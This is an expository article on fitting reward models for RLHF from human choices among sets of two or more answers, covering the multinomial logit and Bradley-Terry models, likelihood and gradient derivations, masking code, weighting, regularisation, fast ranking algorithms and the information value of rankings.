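# Estimating reward models from human choices among several options

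## How a person's choice is linked to a reward

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and one possible answer and returns a number, the reward, which should be higher the more people like the answer. Developers of language models use reward models because nobody has a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, but almost anyone can pick the best of a few answers. Estimating a reward model means working back from many such picks to the rewards that best explain them. Economists and psychologists have done this kind of work for decades using different terms. Koyejo notes in the course slides *Human Preference Models* that "utility" in choice modelling is "reward" in reinforcement learning.

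Many reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. An engineer ordinarily writes the scoring rule, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines RLHF as using human feedback instead. Developers have a language model produce several answers to each of a set of prompts, ask people which answer is best, and fit a reward model to these choices. They then train the policy, the language model whose behaviour they want to change. The policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards high scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from where it started. In the pipeline that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*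 (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes as standard, an earlier stage trains the language model to imitate answers that people wrote.

Kaufmann and colleagues list practical advantages of using a reward model as an intermediate step. Fitting one is ordinary supervised learning, developers can test it separately, and it can score any number of answers that no person has read. Because it scores unread answers, an error in the reward model can affect every answer the policy trains on.

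### What a record contains

The raw material is the record: a prompt, the options a person saw, and the person's answer. Take an invented one. Somebody types, "My basil keeps wilting even though I water it every day. What should I do?" Three answers appear on the screen:

- A: "Daily watering is probably the cause. Let the top of the soil dry out before you water again, and check that the pot drains."
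- B: "Basil likes sun and water. Try moving it to a brighter window."
- C: "Basil is a herb in the mint family and is popular in Italian cooking."

The person picks A. In symbols, the prompt is $x$, the choice set is $C = \{y_A, y_B, y_C\}$ and the choice is $y_A$. The record contains no score for A and no measure of how close B came to being chosen.

Choice sets differ in size for practical reasons. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and 21 language models. The first message in each conversation got up to four answers, each from a different model. If a model failed or took longer than 30 seconds, the researchers dropped its answer, and the person saw fewer than four. Each later message got two answers, both from the model that had scored highest at the start. In total, 27,172 messages got 68,371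 answers, or about 2.5 per message. People rated each answer on a slider, and the highest-rated one can be treated as their choice. Liu and colleagues reproduce a two-answer record from PRISM in which a person asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

The number of options can vary between records for other ordinary reasons. A safety filter may remove an answer before anyone sees it, or a team may merge an old dataset with two options per record and a new one with four. A messaging product that suggests replies collects records as a by-product, and the number of options in each depends on how many fit on the screen.

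### From rewards to choice probabilities

To get from rewards to choices, and later back again, an analyst needs a statement of how likely each choice is for given rewards. The usual starting point is random utility. Write $r_i$ for the reward $r(x, y_i)$ of option $i$, and suppose that its appeal to the person at the moment of choosing is

$$U_i = r_i + \varepsilon_i .$$

The reward $r_i$ is the systematic part of $U_i$. The noise $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else that affects a particular choice, such as a mood, a misreading, or a personal taste that the reward model does not capture. The person picks the option with the largest $U_i$.

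People's choices are noisy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that the researchers who designed the task agreed with one another on the best of four texts only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. If people always picked the option with the highest reward, a choice of A would show only that A's reward is at least as high as the others'. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives this as the limiting case for a highly rational chooser. Including noise in the model is useful because it makes the frequency of A's wins informative about the size of the gap between its reward and the others'.

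The noise still needs a probability distribution. The standard assumption is that each $\varepsilon_i$ follows the Gumbel distribution, also called the type I extreme value distribution, independently of the others. Its cumulative distribution and its density are

$$F(t) = \Pr(\varepsilon \le t) = e^{-e^{-t}}, \qquad f(t) = e^{-t}\, e^{-e^{-t}} .$$

The density is bell-shaped with a longer tail on the right, and it has a mean of about 0.58 and a standard deviation of about 1.28.

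Now fix the noise of option $i$ at some value $t$. Option $i$ beats a rival $j$ when $r_j + \varepsilon_j < r_i + t$, that is, when $\varepsilon_j < t + r_i - r_j$. The cumulative distribution gives the probability of that event, $\exp(-e^{-t} e^{r_j - r_i})$. Because the noise terms are independent, the probability of beating every rival is the product

$$\Pr(i \text{ wins} \mid \varepsilon_i = t) = \prod_{j \neq i} \exp\!\left(-e^{-t} e^{r_j - r_i}\right).$$

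The value $t$ is itself random, so the next step is to average over it, weighting by the density $f(t)$. The density contributes a factor $\exp(-e^{-t})$, which is exactly what the product lacks for $j = i$, since $e^{r_i - r_i} = 1$. All the exponents then collect into one sum over the whole choice set:

$$P(i \mid C) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t} \exp\!\left(-e^{-t} S\right) dt, \qquad S = \sum_{j \in C} e^{r_j - r_i} .$$

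Substituting $s = e^{-t}$ turns the integral into $\int_0^\infty e^{-Ss}\, ds = 1/S$. Multiplying top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

$$P(i \mid C) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j \in C} e^{r_j}} .$$

In the multinomial logit model, a person chooses an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. In machine learning, the function that turns rewards into these probabilities is called softmax. Economists often call the model "conditional logit" when, as here, the characteristics vary across the options while the parameters stay the same. Heckman (2023) explains this distinction in *Probabilistic Choice Models*.

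With rewards of 2, 1 and −0.5 for the three basil answers, the arithmetic runs as follows.

| Answer | Reward $r$ | $e^{r}$ | Probability of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 7.389 | 0.690 |
| B | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.254 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.607 | 0.057 |
| Sum | | 10.714 | 1 (up to rounding) |

The integral can be checked by simulation. Each trial draws three Gumbel numbers, adds them to 2, 1 and −0.5, and records which total is largest. Over a hundred thousand trials, A should have the largest total about 69% of the time.

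Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* gives a shorter and more intuitive derivation. If each option's appeal is its reward plus independent Gumbel noise, the largest appeal also has a Gumbel distribution, with its peak at the logarithm of the sum of the $e^{r_j}$. One composite rival can therefore replace all of an option's rivals. For answer A, the composite of B and C has a reward of $\log(2.718 + 0.607) = 1.20$. This is higher than B's own reward of 1 because the noise sometimes makes C more appealing than B.

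### Two options, and the odds between them

Nothing in the derivation depends on the number of options. Take C off the screen and the sum in the denominator has two terms left:

$$P(A \mid \{A, B\}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} .$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person chooses one of two answers depends only on the gap between the two answers' rewards. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The same reward function applies to records with two options or seven, and only the terms in the denominator of the choice probability change.

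Dividing the probabilities of any two options in the same set cancels the denominator:

$$\frac{P(i \mid C)}{P(k \mid C)} = e^{r_i - r_k} .$$

The right side of the equation does not include any third option, so the odds between two options do not depend on what else is in the choice set. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In the basil example, the odds of A over B are 0.690 to 0.254, or 2.72 to 1. Without C, the probabilities become 0.731 and 0.269, and the odds are still 2.72 to 1. Under the formula, adding a new option therefore reduces the probability of each existing option by the same proportion.

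Conversely, Heckman shows that IIA leads to the multinomial logit if every option has some chance of being chosen, without any assumption about noise. Let $z$ be any option in the set, and define the reward $r(y)$ as the logarithm of the odds of $y$ over $z$ when a person sees only those two. By IIA, the same odds hold in the full set, so $P(y \mid C) = e^{r(y)} P(z \mid C)$. The probabilities must add up to one, which fixes $P(z \mid C)$ and gives the multinomial logit. An analyst who adopts the formula therefore also accepts IIA, although choice theorists have known since 1960 that near-identical options can break it, as Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) recall in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*.

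### From taste tests and highways to language models

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of noisy comparison in 1927 that used normal noise, whereas the logit uses Gumbel (extreme value) noise. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the two-option Bradley-Terry model in 1952. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived the general formula from IIA, which is why many authors call the property Luce's axiom. According to the chapter *Logit* (2009) in Train's textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, Jacob Marschak showed in 1960 that Luce's axioms are consistent with utility maximisation, Anthony Marley showed that extreme value noise leads to the formula, and the economist Daniel McFadden proved in 1974 that, conversely, the formula requires extreme value noise.

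McFadden (1976), in a footnote to *Quantal Choice Analysis*, a survey of the field, traces the work to the theories of Luce and Marschak and to a practical question from Phoebe Cottingham about how to analyse decisions on highway routes. McFadden wrote a program to fit the model in 1965. The paper that became the standard reference, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, circulated as a working paper in November 1972. McFadden also used such models to forecast demand for the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit system before it opened. The logit was favoured in large part because it was easier to compute. With normal noise, the choice probabilities have no closed form, and the 1976 survey rates computing them numerically as easy for three options, demanding for four or five and impractical beyond that.

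Language models came to the formula in 2019. Ziegler and colleagues, at OpenAI, wanted to train a model to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. They had found that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, so they asked for choices: each labeller read a prompt and four texts and picked the best. They showed four because reading the prompt takes time, and a larger set spreads that cost over more options. To build the reward model they took GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and added a layer that turns its final internal representation into one number. The loss was the multinomial logit for sets of four. With $b$ for the labeller's pick,

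$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{r(x, y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x, y_i)}}\right].$$

The paper prints this without the minus sign, so minimising the printed version lowers the rewards of the chosen texts.

After fitting the reward model and rescaling its output, the team trained the policy $\pi$ on a modified reward,

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)},$$

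where $\rho$ is the original language model and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting away from it. For the stories, 5,000 four-way choices were enough. Labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's in 88% of cases when the aim was cheerful text and in 86% when it was vivid description.

The summarisation policy trained with 60,000 labels mostly copied whole sentences from the source. These made up 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in its summaries of news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labellers looked for copying because it is a quick way to check accuracy. A fitted reward reflects what people chose under the conditions of the task, including any shortcuts they took, so a good fit is not evidence that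 those choices matched what the researchers wanted.

Pairs then became the usual format. Liu and colleagues build their whole survey around them, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) defines preference data as a prompt with one winning and one losing answer. For a set of two, the four-way loss reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss, so a program written for sets of any size also handles pairs. To use a program written only for pairs, the analyst must first split each four-option record into pairs, which changes the data behind the estimate.

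## Writing and maximising the likelihood when choice sets differ in size

Maximum likelihood can use a four-option record whole. It finds the reward function under which the recorded choices are most probable. Number the records $k = 1, \dots, n$. Record $k$ has a prompt $x_k$, a choice set $C_k$ and a chosen option $c_k$. The parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that define the reward function, such as the weights of a neural network. If people choose independently of one another, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the multinomial logit probabilities, and taking the logarithm gives

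$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \Big[\, r_\theta(x_k, c_k) - \log \sum_{y \in C_k} e^{r_\theta(x_k, y)} \Big].$$

The inner sum runs over each record's own choice set. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) uses the same log-likelihood for records of varying size, except with an extra 1 in each denominator because labellers could also reject every answer. Training software usually minimises the loss, $-\ell$, instead of maximising $\ell$.

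Large sets need no correction. A good answer wins less often against six rivals than against one, and the denominator already accounts for this. At the true rewards, each recorded choice is a random draw from the probabilities that the formula gives for that record's set, so prediction errors average out to zero within sets of two, within sets of seven, and in any mixture of them. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, makes the same point about rankings, using the example of a season of athletics meets with varying numbers of teams.

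This argument holds only if the same reward function applies to sets of every size, as IIA implies, and the options shown are unrelated to the noise in the person's choice. A messaging product that shows extra suggestions whenever the user hesitates breaks the second condition, because the hesitation is part of the noise.

The size of the set affects how to read the loss. Guessing at random gives a loss of $\log J$ on a set of $J$ options, which is 0.69 for two options, 1.39 for four and 1.95 for seven. An average loss of 0.9 is worse than guessing on pairs but much better than guessing on sets of four, so it is best to report the loss separately for each set size.

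### The gradient

To improve the fit, a program needs to know how the log-likelihood changes when each reward changes. Take one record and differentiate with respect to the reward $r_i$ of one of its options. The first term contributes 1 if option $i$ is the chosen one and 0 otherwise. The logarithm contributes $e^{r_i}$ divided by the sum, which is the predicted probability of $i$. So

$$\frac{\partial \ell_k}{\partial r_i} = \mathbf{1}[i = c_k] - P(i \mid C_k),$$

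the observed choice minus the predicted probability.

Suppose three options a, b and c currently have rewards of 1, 0 and −1. In the first record, a person saw a and b and chose a. In the second, a person saw all three and chose b.

| | a | b | c | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record one: predicted probability | 0.731 | 0.269 | not shown | |
| Record one: gradient | 0.269 | −0.269 | 0 | 0.313 |
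| Record two: predicted probability | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | |
| Record two: gradient | −0.665 | 0.755 | −0.090 | 1.408 |
| Sum of the gradients | −0.396 | 0.486 | −0.090 | 1.721 |

Option a was chosen in one record and passed over in another, but its reward should fall because the first outcome was likely and the second was unlikely, and unlikely outcomes have larger gradients. A gradient descent step of size 0.5 changes the rewards to 0.802, 0.243 and −1.045 and reduces the total loss from 1.721 to 1.559.

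The entries of the summed gradient add up to zero, as they do for any single record, because the observed choice and the predicted probabilities each add up to one in each record. Raising all three rewards by the same amount changes no probability, so the choices don't determine the reward's zero point.

In a reward model the options do not have free-standing rewards. The parameters determine all of them together, and the chain rule gives

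$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell_k = \sum_{i \in C_k} \big(\mathbf{1}[i = c_k] - P(i \mid C_k)\big)\, \nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(x_k, y_i).$$

### Curvature, and what neural networks lose

Differentiating once more gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry for options $i$ and $j$ of the same record is $p_i p_j$ if $i \ne j$ and $-p_i(1 - p_i)$ if $i = j$, where $p_i$ is short for $P(i \mid C_k)$. If the reward of each option $i$ changes at rate $v_i$, the second derivative along that direction is minus the variance of the rates, weighted by the choice probabilities. A variance is never negative, so the log-likelihood is concave in the rewards.

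The log-likelihood is also concave in the parameters when the reward is linear, $r_\theta(x, y) = \theta^\top \phi(x, y)$, where $\phi$ is a vector of features of the prompt and option. Its Hessian is then minus the sum, over records, of the covariance matrix of the features within each choice set. Because the function is concave, an optimiser that reaches a point where the gradient is zero has found the maximum. Liu and colleagues point out that for pairs, the problem becomes an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two options' features.

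The maximum can be unique only if every direction in parameter space changes the odds in at least one record. *Parameter estimation in softmax decision-making models with linear objective functions* (Reverdy and Leonard, 2015) gives a test for this that uses a matrix of features, with the last option's features set to zero. As printed, the test is too lenient, because a feature that equals 1 for every option passes it even though it affects no choice. Subtracting the last option's features from the others fixes this. A record with $J$ options then contributes at most $J - 1$ independent comparisons, and the total over all records must be at least the number of parameters. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, so a linear reward on those features needs at least 4,096 pairs or 1,366 sets of four.

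The Hessian also gives error bars, because in large samples the inverse of $-H$ at the maximum approximates the covariance matrix of the estimates. Reverdy and Leonard checked this by simulating choices among ten options with one parameter whose true value was 4. With more than 100 choices, the theoretical and simulated 95% intervals agreed closely. With fewer than 50 choices, the estimates were too high on average, which made the choices look more predictable than they were.

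The log-likelihood is no longer concave when a neural network's inner layers are also trained. The smallest example is the two-parameter reward $r = \theta_1 \theta_2 f(y)$. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give identical rewards, and halfway between them, at (0, 0), every reward is zero. If (1, 1) fits the data better than guessing, the log-likelihood is lower at (0, 0) than at either setting, so it is not concave. Two training runs with different random starts can therefore end in different reward models, and the simple error bars no longer apply. Training only the last linear layer, with the rest of the network frozen, restores concavity.

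### Fitting a neural reward model

The network scores one option at a time, so the same architecture works however many options a record has. Each training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of records and keep all the options of a record together, since the denominator needs every one.
2. Join each option to its prompt, run the text through the network and read off one reward.
3. Arrange the rewards in a grid with one row per record and as many columns as the largest set. Mark the cells that hold no option.
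4. Set the marked cells to minus infinity, so that their exponentials are zero.
5. Compute each record's loss, average the losses and change the parameters by a small step against the gradient of the average.

In PyTorch, a common machine learning library, the last two steps up to the loss take three lines:

```python
# reward: records x columns; shown: True where an option exists
# choice: column of the chosen option in each record
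reward = reward.masked_fill(~shown, float("-inf"))
picked = reward.gather(1, choice[:, None]).squeeze(1)
loss = (torch.logsumexp(reward, dim=1) - picked).mean()
```

The function `logsumexp` avoids a numerical trap. In 16-bit half precision the exponential of any reward above about 11 is too large to store, and in 32-bit arithmetic the limit is about 88. With $m$ for the largest reward in the row, the function uses the identity

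$$\log \sum_j e^{r_j} = m + \log \sum_j e^{r_j - m},$$

in which no exponential exceeds 1.

A missing mask is easy to overlook because training still runs. If the empty cell in record one holds a reward of 0, the denominator gains an extra $e^0 = 1$ and the predicted probability of a falls from 0.731 to 0.576. This is the formula Rho and Lee use for labellers who may reject every answer, but the labellers here could not do so. A record with a single option has zero loss and zero gradient, so it is harmless apart from the wasted computing time.

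Memory grows with the total number of options in the batch, because training software stores the network's intermediate results for every option until it has computed the gradient. A batch of 64 pairs requires storing results for 128 options, and a batch of 64 seven-option records requires storing them for 448. The network should therefore score only real options. The program should fill in the empty cells of the reward grid afterwards, which adds little memory because the grid takes almost no space.

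If a single large record does not fit in memory, the program can use the gradient formula to process it in two passes. It first scores all the options without storing intermediate results and computes the choice probabilities. It then runs the options through the network again one at a time, multiplies each option's gradient by its observed-minus-predicted value, and adds up the results. This gives the same gradient as processing the whole record at once, provided that random elements such as dropout are identical in the two passes. The method requires one more forward pass per option.

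Many teams instead limit a batch by its number of words. Batches of large choice sets then contain fewer records, so averaging within each batch gives each of those records more influence. Dividing each batch's sum by the same fixed number of records avoids this.

### How much each record counts

The log-likelihood gives every record a weight of 1. Even with equal weights, a choice among seven options, which may take more effort than a choice between two, counts for more in the estimate. If the options are about equally appealing and their features vary independently, a record with $J$ options carries information about a parameter in proportion to $(J-1)/J$, the expected variance within the set. The table compares this with the extra weight that two common schemes add.

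| Options shown | Information in the record, relative to a pair | Extra weight if weighted by set size | Extra weight if weighted by implied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 1.71 | 3.5 | 6 |

If the choice model is right, all three weightings recover the true rewards given enough data, because each record's gradient still averages zero at those rewards. Equal weights give the smallest error. If the model is wrong, no reward function fits every set size, and the weights determine which records the estimated rewards fit best. A team that will use its reward model mainly to pick from large sets might have reason to give those sets more weight, but it should report that it did so.

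Weighting by implied pairs often happens by accident, when a program accepts only pairs. A choice from $J$ options is then split into $J-1$ pairs, each matching the winner with one of the other options. In the worked example, record two becomes "b over a" and "b over c". Its gradient changes from (−0.665, 0.755, −0.090) to (−0.731, 1.000, −0.269), which pushes c down three times as hard. Under IIA, splitting still leads to the right rewards in the long run, because the odds between two options are the same in the full set as in a pair. But the resulting pairs share a winner, so they are not independent, and error bars computed as if they were are too narrow.

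Maystre and Grossglauser (2015), in *Fast and Accurate Inference of Plackett–Luce Models*, measured how much accuracy is lost when rankings are split into pairs. They simulated 64 rankings of 1,024 items, cut each into rankings of between 2 and 1,024 items, and estimated the rewards with and without splitting these into pairs. Splitting into pairs made the estimates markedly less accurate.

Weights must not depend on which option won. Rho and Lee warn against balancing a dataset by outcome when "none of these" is a possible answer. Under their formula for the resulting bias, discarding half of the "none of these" records would raise every answer's estimated reward by $\log 2$, or 0.69, relative to "none of these".

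Neural reward models also have an uneven weighting that nobody chose. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, studied the gradient of the pairwise loss in a network whose last layer is linear. Write $h_w$ and $h_l$ for the network's final internal representations of the winning and losing answers. The size of the gradient at the last layer is

$$\big(1 - P(w \mid \{w, l\})\big)\, \lVert h_w - h_l \rVert .$$

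The first factor is the prediction error, and the second is the distance between the two representations, which also appears in an upper bound on the gradient for the rest of the network. Two programs that differ by one fatal bug may have almost the same representation, and then the pair barely changes the model even if the model ranks them in the wrong order. On RewardBench, a set of test pairs for reward models, the reasoning pairs had the closest representations and the smallest gradients.

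Xie and colleagues propose a remedy, NormBT, which divides each pair's loss by the distance between its representations and multiplies it by a running average of that distance. They compared it with the ordinary loss on two base models and two training sets of 80,000 pairs. Accuracy on the reasoning pairs rose by between 3 and 8 percentage points in all four comparisons, and average accuracy rose by between 1.2 and 1.7 points. Accuracy fell slightly in some other categories. For example, it fell from 86.0% to 83.8% on chat for Llama-3.2-3B trained on the Skywork dataset. Without the running average, the gemma-2b model's average score was lower than with the ordinary loss.

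Any logistic regression gives more influence to pairs whose features differ more, because those pairs carry more information about the parameters. Xie and colleagues call this effect a bias, though it is not one in the statistical sense. If the model were correct and training reached the maximum of the likelihood, dividing by distance would only make the estimates noisier. The gains therefore suggest that real reward models are far from meeting those conditions, or that the benchmark contains more pairs with similar features than the training data. Xie and colleagues tested only pairs. In a larger set, the gradient at the last layer is the chosen option's representation minus the probability-weighted average over the whole set, so a set of very similar answers also has a weak gradient.

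### When there is no finite maximum

Nobody chose c in either record of the worked example, so lowering its reward always improves the fit. As that reward falls towards minus infinity, the best rewards for a and b become equal and the total loss approaches 1.386 without reaching it. A program would keep lowering the reward of c until it reached its step limit, and the value it reported for c would depend on when it stopped.

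For a fixed list of items, each with its own reward, the mathematician Lester Ford gave the exact condition in 1957. However one divides the items into two groups, some item in each group must beat some item in the other at least once. Hunter shows that the condition still holds for comparisons of more than two items. It can fail in two ways:

- One group always beats the other. Raising the rewards of the whole winning group then always improves the fit, and there is no maximum. A single item that always wins or never wins is the simplest case.
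- No choice set contains items from both groups. The rewards within each group may be well determined, but the gap between the groups can take any value without affecting the fit.

A program can check the condition before fitting by treating the items as points and drawing an arrow from each rejected option to the chosen one in the same record. A finite maximum exists if every item can be reached from every other by following the arrows. In the worked example, no arrow leads to c. Adding a third record, in which a person chose c over a, makes every item reachable from every other, so all three rewards become finite.

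Real data often fail the test. Before fitting the results of the 36 races in the 2002 NASCAR season, Hunter had to remove four of the 87 drivers because they had come last in every race they entered. Sparse records can also make finite estimates unreliable. P. Jones, who came fourth in the only race they entered, received a reward of 4.15 with a standard error of 1.57. M. Martin, who finished about twelfth on average over 36 races, received 2.08 with a standard error of 1.05.

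Data for reward models fail Ford's condition because nobody compares answers to different prompts, such as one about basil and one about South Africa. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 answers for HH-RLHF, a public dataset about helpful and harmless chatbot behaviour, so a typical answer appears only once. As Fang, Han and colleagues explain, this lack of connections does no harm when one shared function computes all the rewards. What the function learns from answers about basil can then carry over to answers about tomatoes. But the gap in reward between answers to different prompts, which people never compare directly, still depends on the function's form.

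Even when all choice sets share one reward function, the likelihood may have no maximum at finite parameter values. If some parameters of a linear reward give the chosen option the highest reward in every record, doubling them doubles every gap and raises the likelihood each time. With 4,096 features and no more than 4,096 pairs, such parameters almost always exist. Having just enough records to identify the parameters is therefore far from enough to estimate them well. A large neural network can usually fit every choice in its training data, and its rewards then keep spreading apart as training continues.

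Regularisation prevents this by penalising large values. The common ridge penalty subtracts $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of the squared rewards, or of the squared parameters, from the log-likelihood. In concave problems this guarantees a single finite maximum, whatever people chose. For the two original records of the worked example, $\lambda = 0.1$ gives rewards of 0.50, 0.50 and −1.00 for a, b and c, while $\lambda = 0.01$ gives 1.05, 1.05 and −2.10. The data make a and b equal in both cases, but the gap between them and c depends mostly on the penalty, so anyone reporting that gap should also report $\lambda$.

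The ridge penalty is equivalent to a normal prior on the rewards, centred at zero. Fang and colleagues describe another prior that has the same effect as adding invented comparisons to the data. For neural networks, engineers usually penalise the weights or stop training when the loss on held-out records starts to rise. All of these methods pull the rewards closer together, which makes the model's predicted probabilities less extreme.

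### Faster methods for short lists

Some projects need only one score for each item on a fixed list. One example is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from anonymous language models. Fang and colleagues list a release of its data with 136,000 comparisons among 53 models. Ordinary gradient methods work here, but there are simpler methods that need no step size.

The minorise-maximise method works with the strengths $\gamma_i = e^{r_i}$. The awkward part of the log-likelihood is the logarithm of a sum, which ties all the strengths in a set together. Hunter replaces each such logarithm with its tangent line at the current strengths. The result lies below the log-likelihood everywhere and touches it at the current point, so raising it must also raise the log-likelihood. It also splits into separate problems, one for each item, with the solution

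$$\gamma_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{W_i}{\sum_{k:\, i \in C_k} 1 \big/ \sum_{j \in C_k} \gamma_j},$$

where $W_i$ is the number of records that item $i$ won. Sets of any size fit into the formula. Put another way, the method multiplies each strength by the item's actual number of wins divided by its predicted number.

We can apply this method to the three records in which a beat b, b beat a and c, and c beat a. With all strengths equal to 1, the predicted numbers of wins are 1.33 for a and 0.83 each for b and c, while each actually won once. The new strengths are 0.75 for a and 1.2 each for b and c, so the ratio of a's strength to b's is 0.625. A second round gives a ratio of 0.6182, and the exact ratio is 0.6180.

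On the NASCAR data, the MM method needed 26 rounds and 0.22 million arithmetic operations. Newton's method, which uses the Hessian, took 10 rounds but 14.45 million operations, and Hunter had to add a safeguard because the plain version ran into problems. *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models* (Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou, 2020) proves that the MM method converges at the same rate as gradient descent with the best constant step size, up to a constant factor. Both are slower when the comparisons connect the items poorly, for example when there are few comparisons between two groups of items. *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (2019) also covers choices among more than two items.

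Mark Newman's newer update rule (2023) rearranges the same equations. Fang and colleagues tested it on one simulated and three real datasets of pairs, and it needed the fewest passes through the data on all four. They advise updating the items one after another, since updating them all at once can make the rule diverge. *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025) covers sets of more than two. For items with few records, the Bayesian version of minorise-maximise in *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* (2010) adds one constant to each item's wins and another to the denominator, which keeps every strength finite and above zero.

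Spectral methods find the same maximum using a random walk over the items. Each move goes from a losing item in some record to that record's winner, so the walk reaches strong items often and leaves them rarely. Maystre and Grossglauser prove that if each record contributes moves at a rate of one divided by the total strength of its set, the share of time the walk spends at each item equals that item's maximum likelihood strength, scaled so that the strengths add up to one.

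The rates depend on the unknown strengths, so the first pass treats all items as equally strong. On the three records above, this gives strengths in the ratio 1 to 1.67 to 1.50 for a, b and c, compared with 1 to 1.62 to 1.62 at the maximum. Repeating the calculation, with rates recomputed from the latest strengths each time, converges to the maximum likelihood estimate. In the paper's simulations, this estimate was always more accurate than a single pass. The repeated method also reached it faster than competing methods on five real datasets, including Hunter's races.

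## How many options to show, and whether to ask for a ranking

A team that is still collecting records has to decide how many answers to put on the screen and what to ask about them. Four questions are common:

- Which of these two answers is better?
- Which of these $K$ answers is best?
- Which $k$ of these $K$ answers are best, in order?
- How do all $K$ answers rank, from best to worst?

The multinomial logit already covers the first two. The Plackett-Luce model extends it to the others by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best answer from the full set, puts it aside, picks the best of the rest, and carries on until one answer is left. Write $r_{(1)}$ for the reward of the answer in first place, $r_{(2)}$ for the one in second place, and so on. The probability of the whole ranking is

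$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{m=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_{(m)}}}{\sum_{l=m}^{K} e^{r_{(l)}}} .$$

For a top-$k$ answer, the product stops after $k$ factors because the person did not order the rest. In the basil example, where the rewards are 2, 1 and −0.5, a person puts A first with probability 0.690 and then B above C with probability 0.818, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.564.

Each factor in the probability of a ranking is an ordinary multinomial logit, so a program written for choices can fit rankings unchanged if the analyst enters each ranking as a series of choices. A ranking of four options becomes three records, with choice sets of four, three and two options.

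The instructions should tell people to start with the best answer, because Plackett-Luce models a ranking as built from the top down. Someone who instead throws out the worst answer first, with probability proportional to $e^{-r}$, puts C last 77% of the time, compared with 80% under Plackett-Luce. If people tick their two favourites without ordering them, the likelihood is the sum of the probabilities of the possible orders. The probability of ticking A and B is 0.564 for A before B plus 0.234 for B before A, or 0.798.

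### How much one answer tells

Statisticians measure the value of a question by its Fisher information, the expected curvature of the log-likelihood. Doubling the information halves the variance of the estimates.

If the reward is linear, the features vary independently from option to option, and the options have nearly equal rewards, one choice among $m$ options gives Fisher information about the reward weights of about $1 - 1/m$ times the covariance matrix of the features. This multiplier is 0.5 for a pair and 0.75 for a choice among four, and it cannot exceed 1 however many options are shown.

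A ranking adds the information from each later choice. When rewards are nearly equal, the first pick leaves behind what is in effect a random set of $K-1$ options, and the same formula applies again. The total is

$$\sum_{m=2}^{K}\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right) = K - \left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1K\right),$$

which for four options is 0.5 + 0.67 + 0.75 = 1.92.

| Options | Best of $K$ | Top two in order | Full ranking | Every pair asked separately |
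|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.42 | 1.92 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.55 | 2.72 | 5 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 1.69 | 4.41 | 10.5 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 1.76 | 6.17 | 18 |

Asking six separate questions about the pairs among four answers yields 3 units of information, compared with 1.92 from ranking them once. Each separate question gets a new judgement with independent noise, whereas a ranking uses a single draw of noise for each answer, which affects all its comparisons. All the figures are smaller when the rewards are far apart, because a predictable choice provides little information. For the same difference in features, a pair with a reward gap of 3 provides less than a fifth of the information of a pair with equal rewards.

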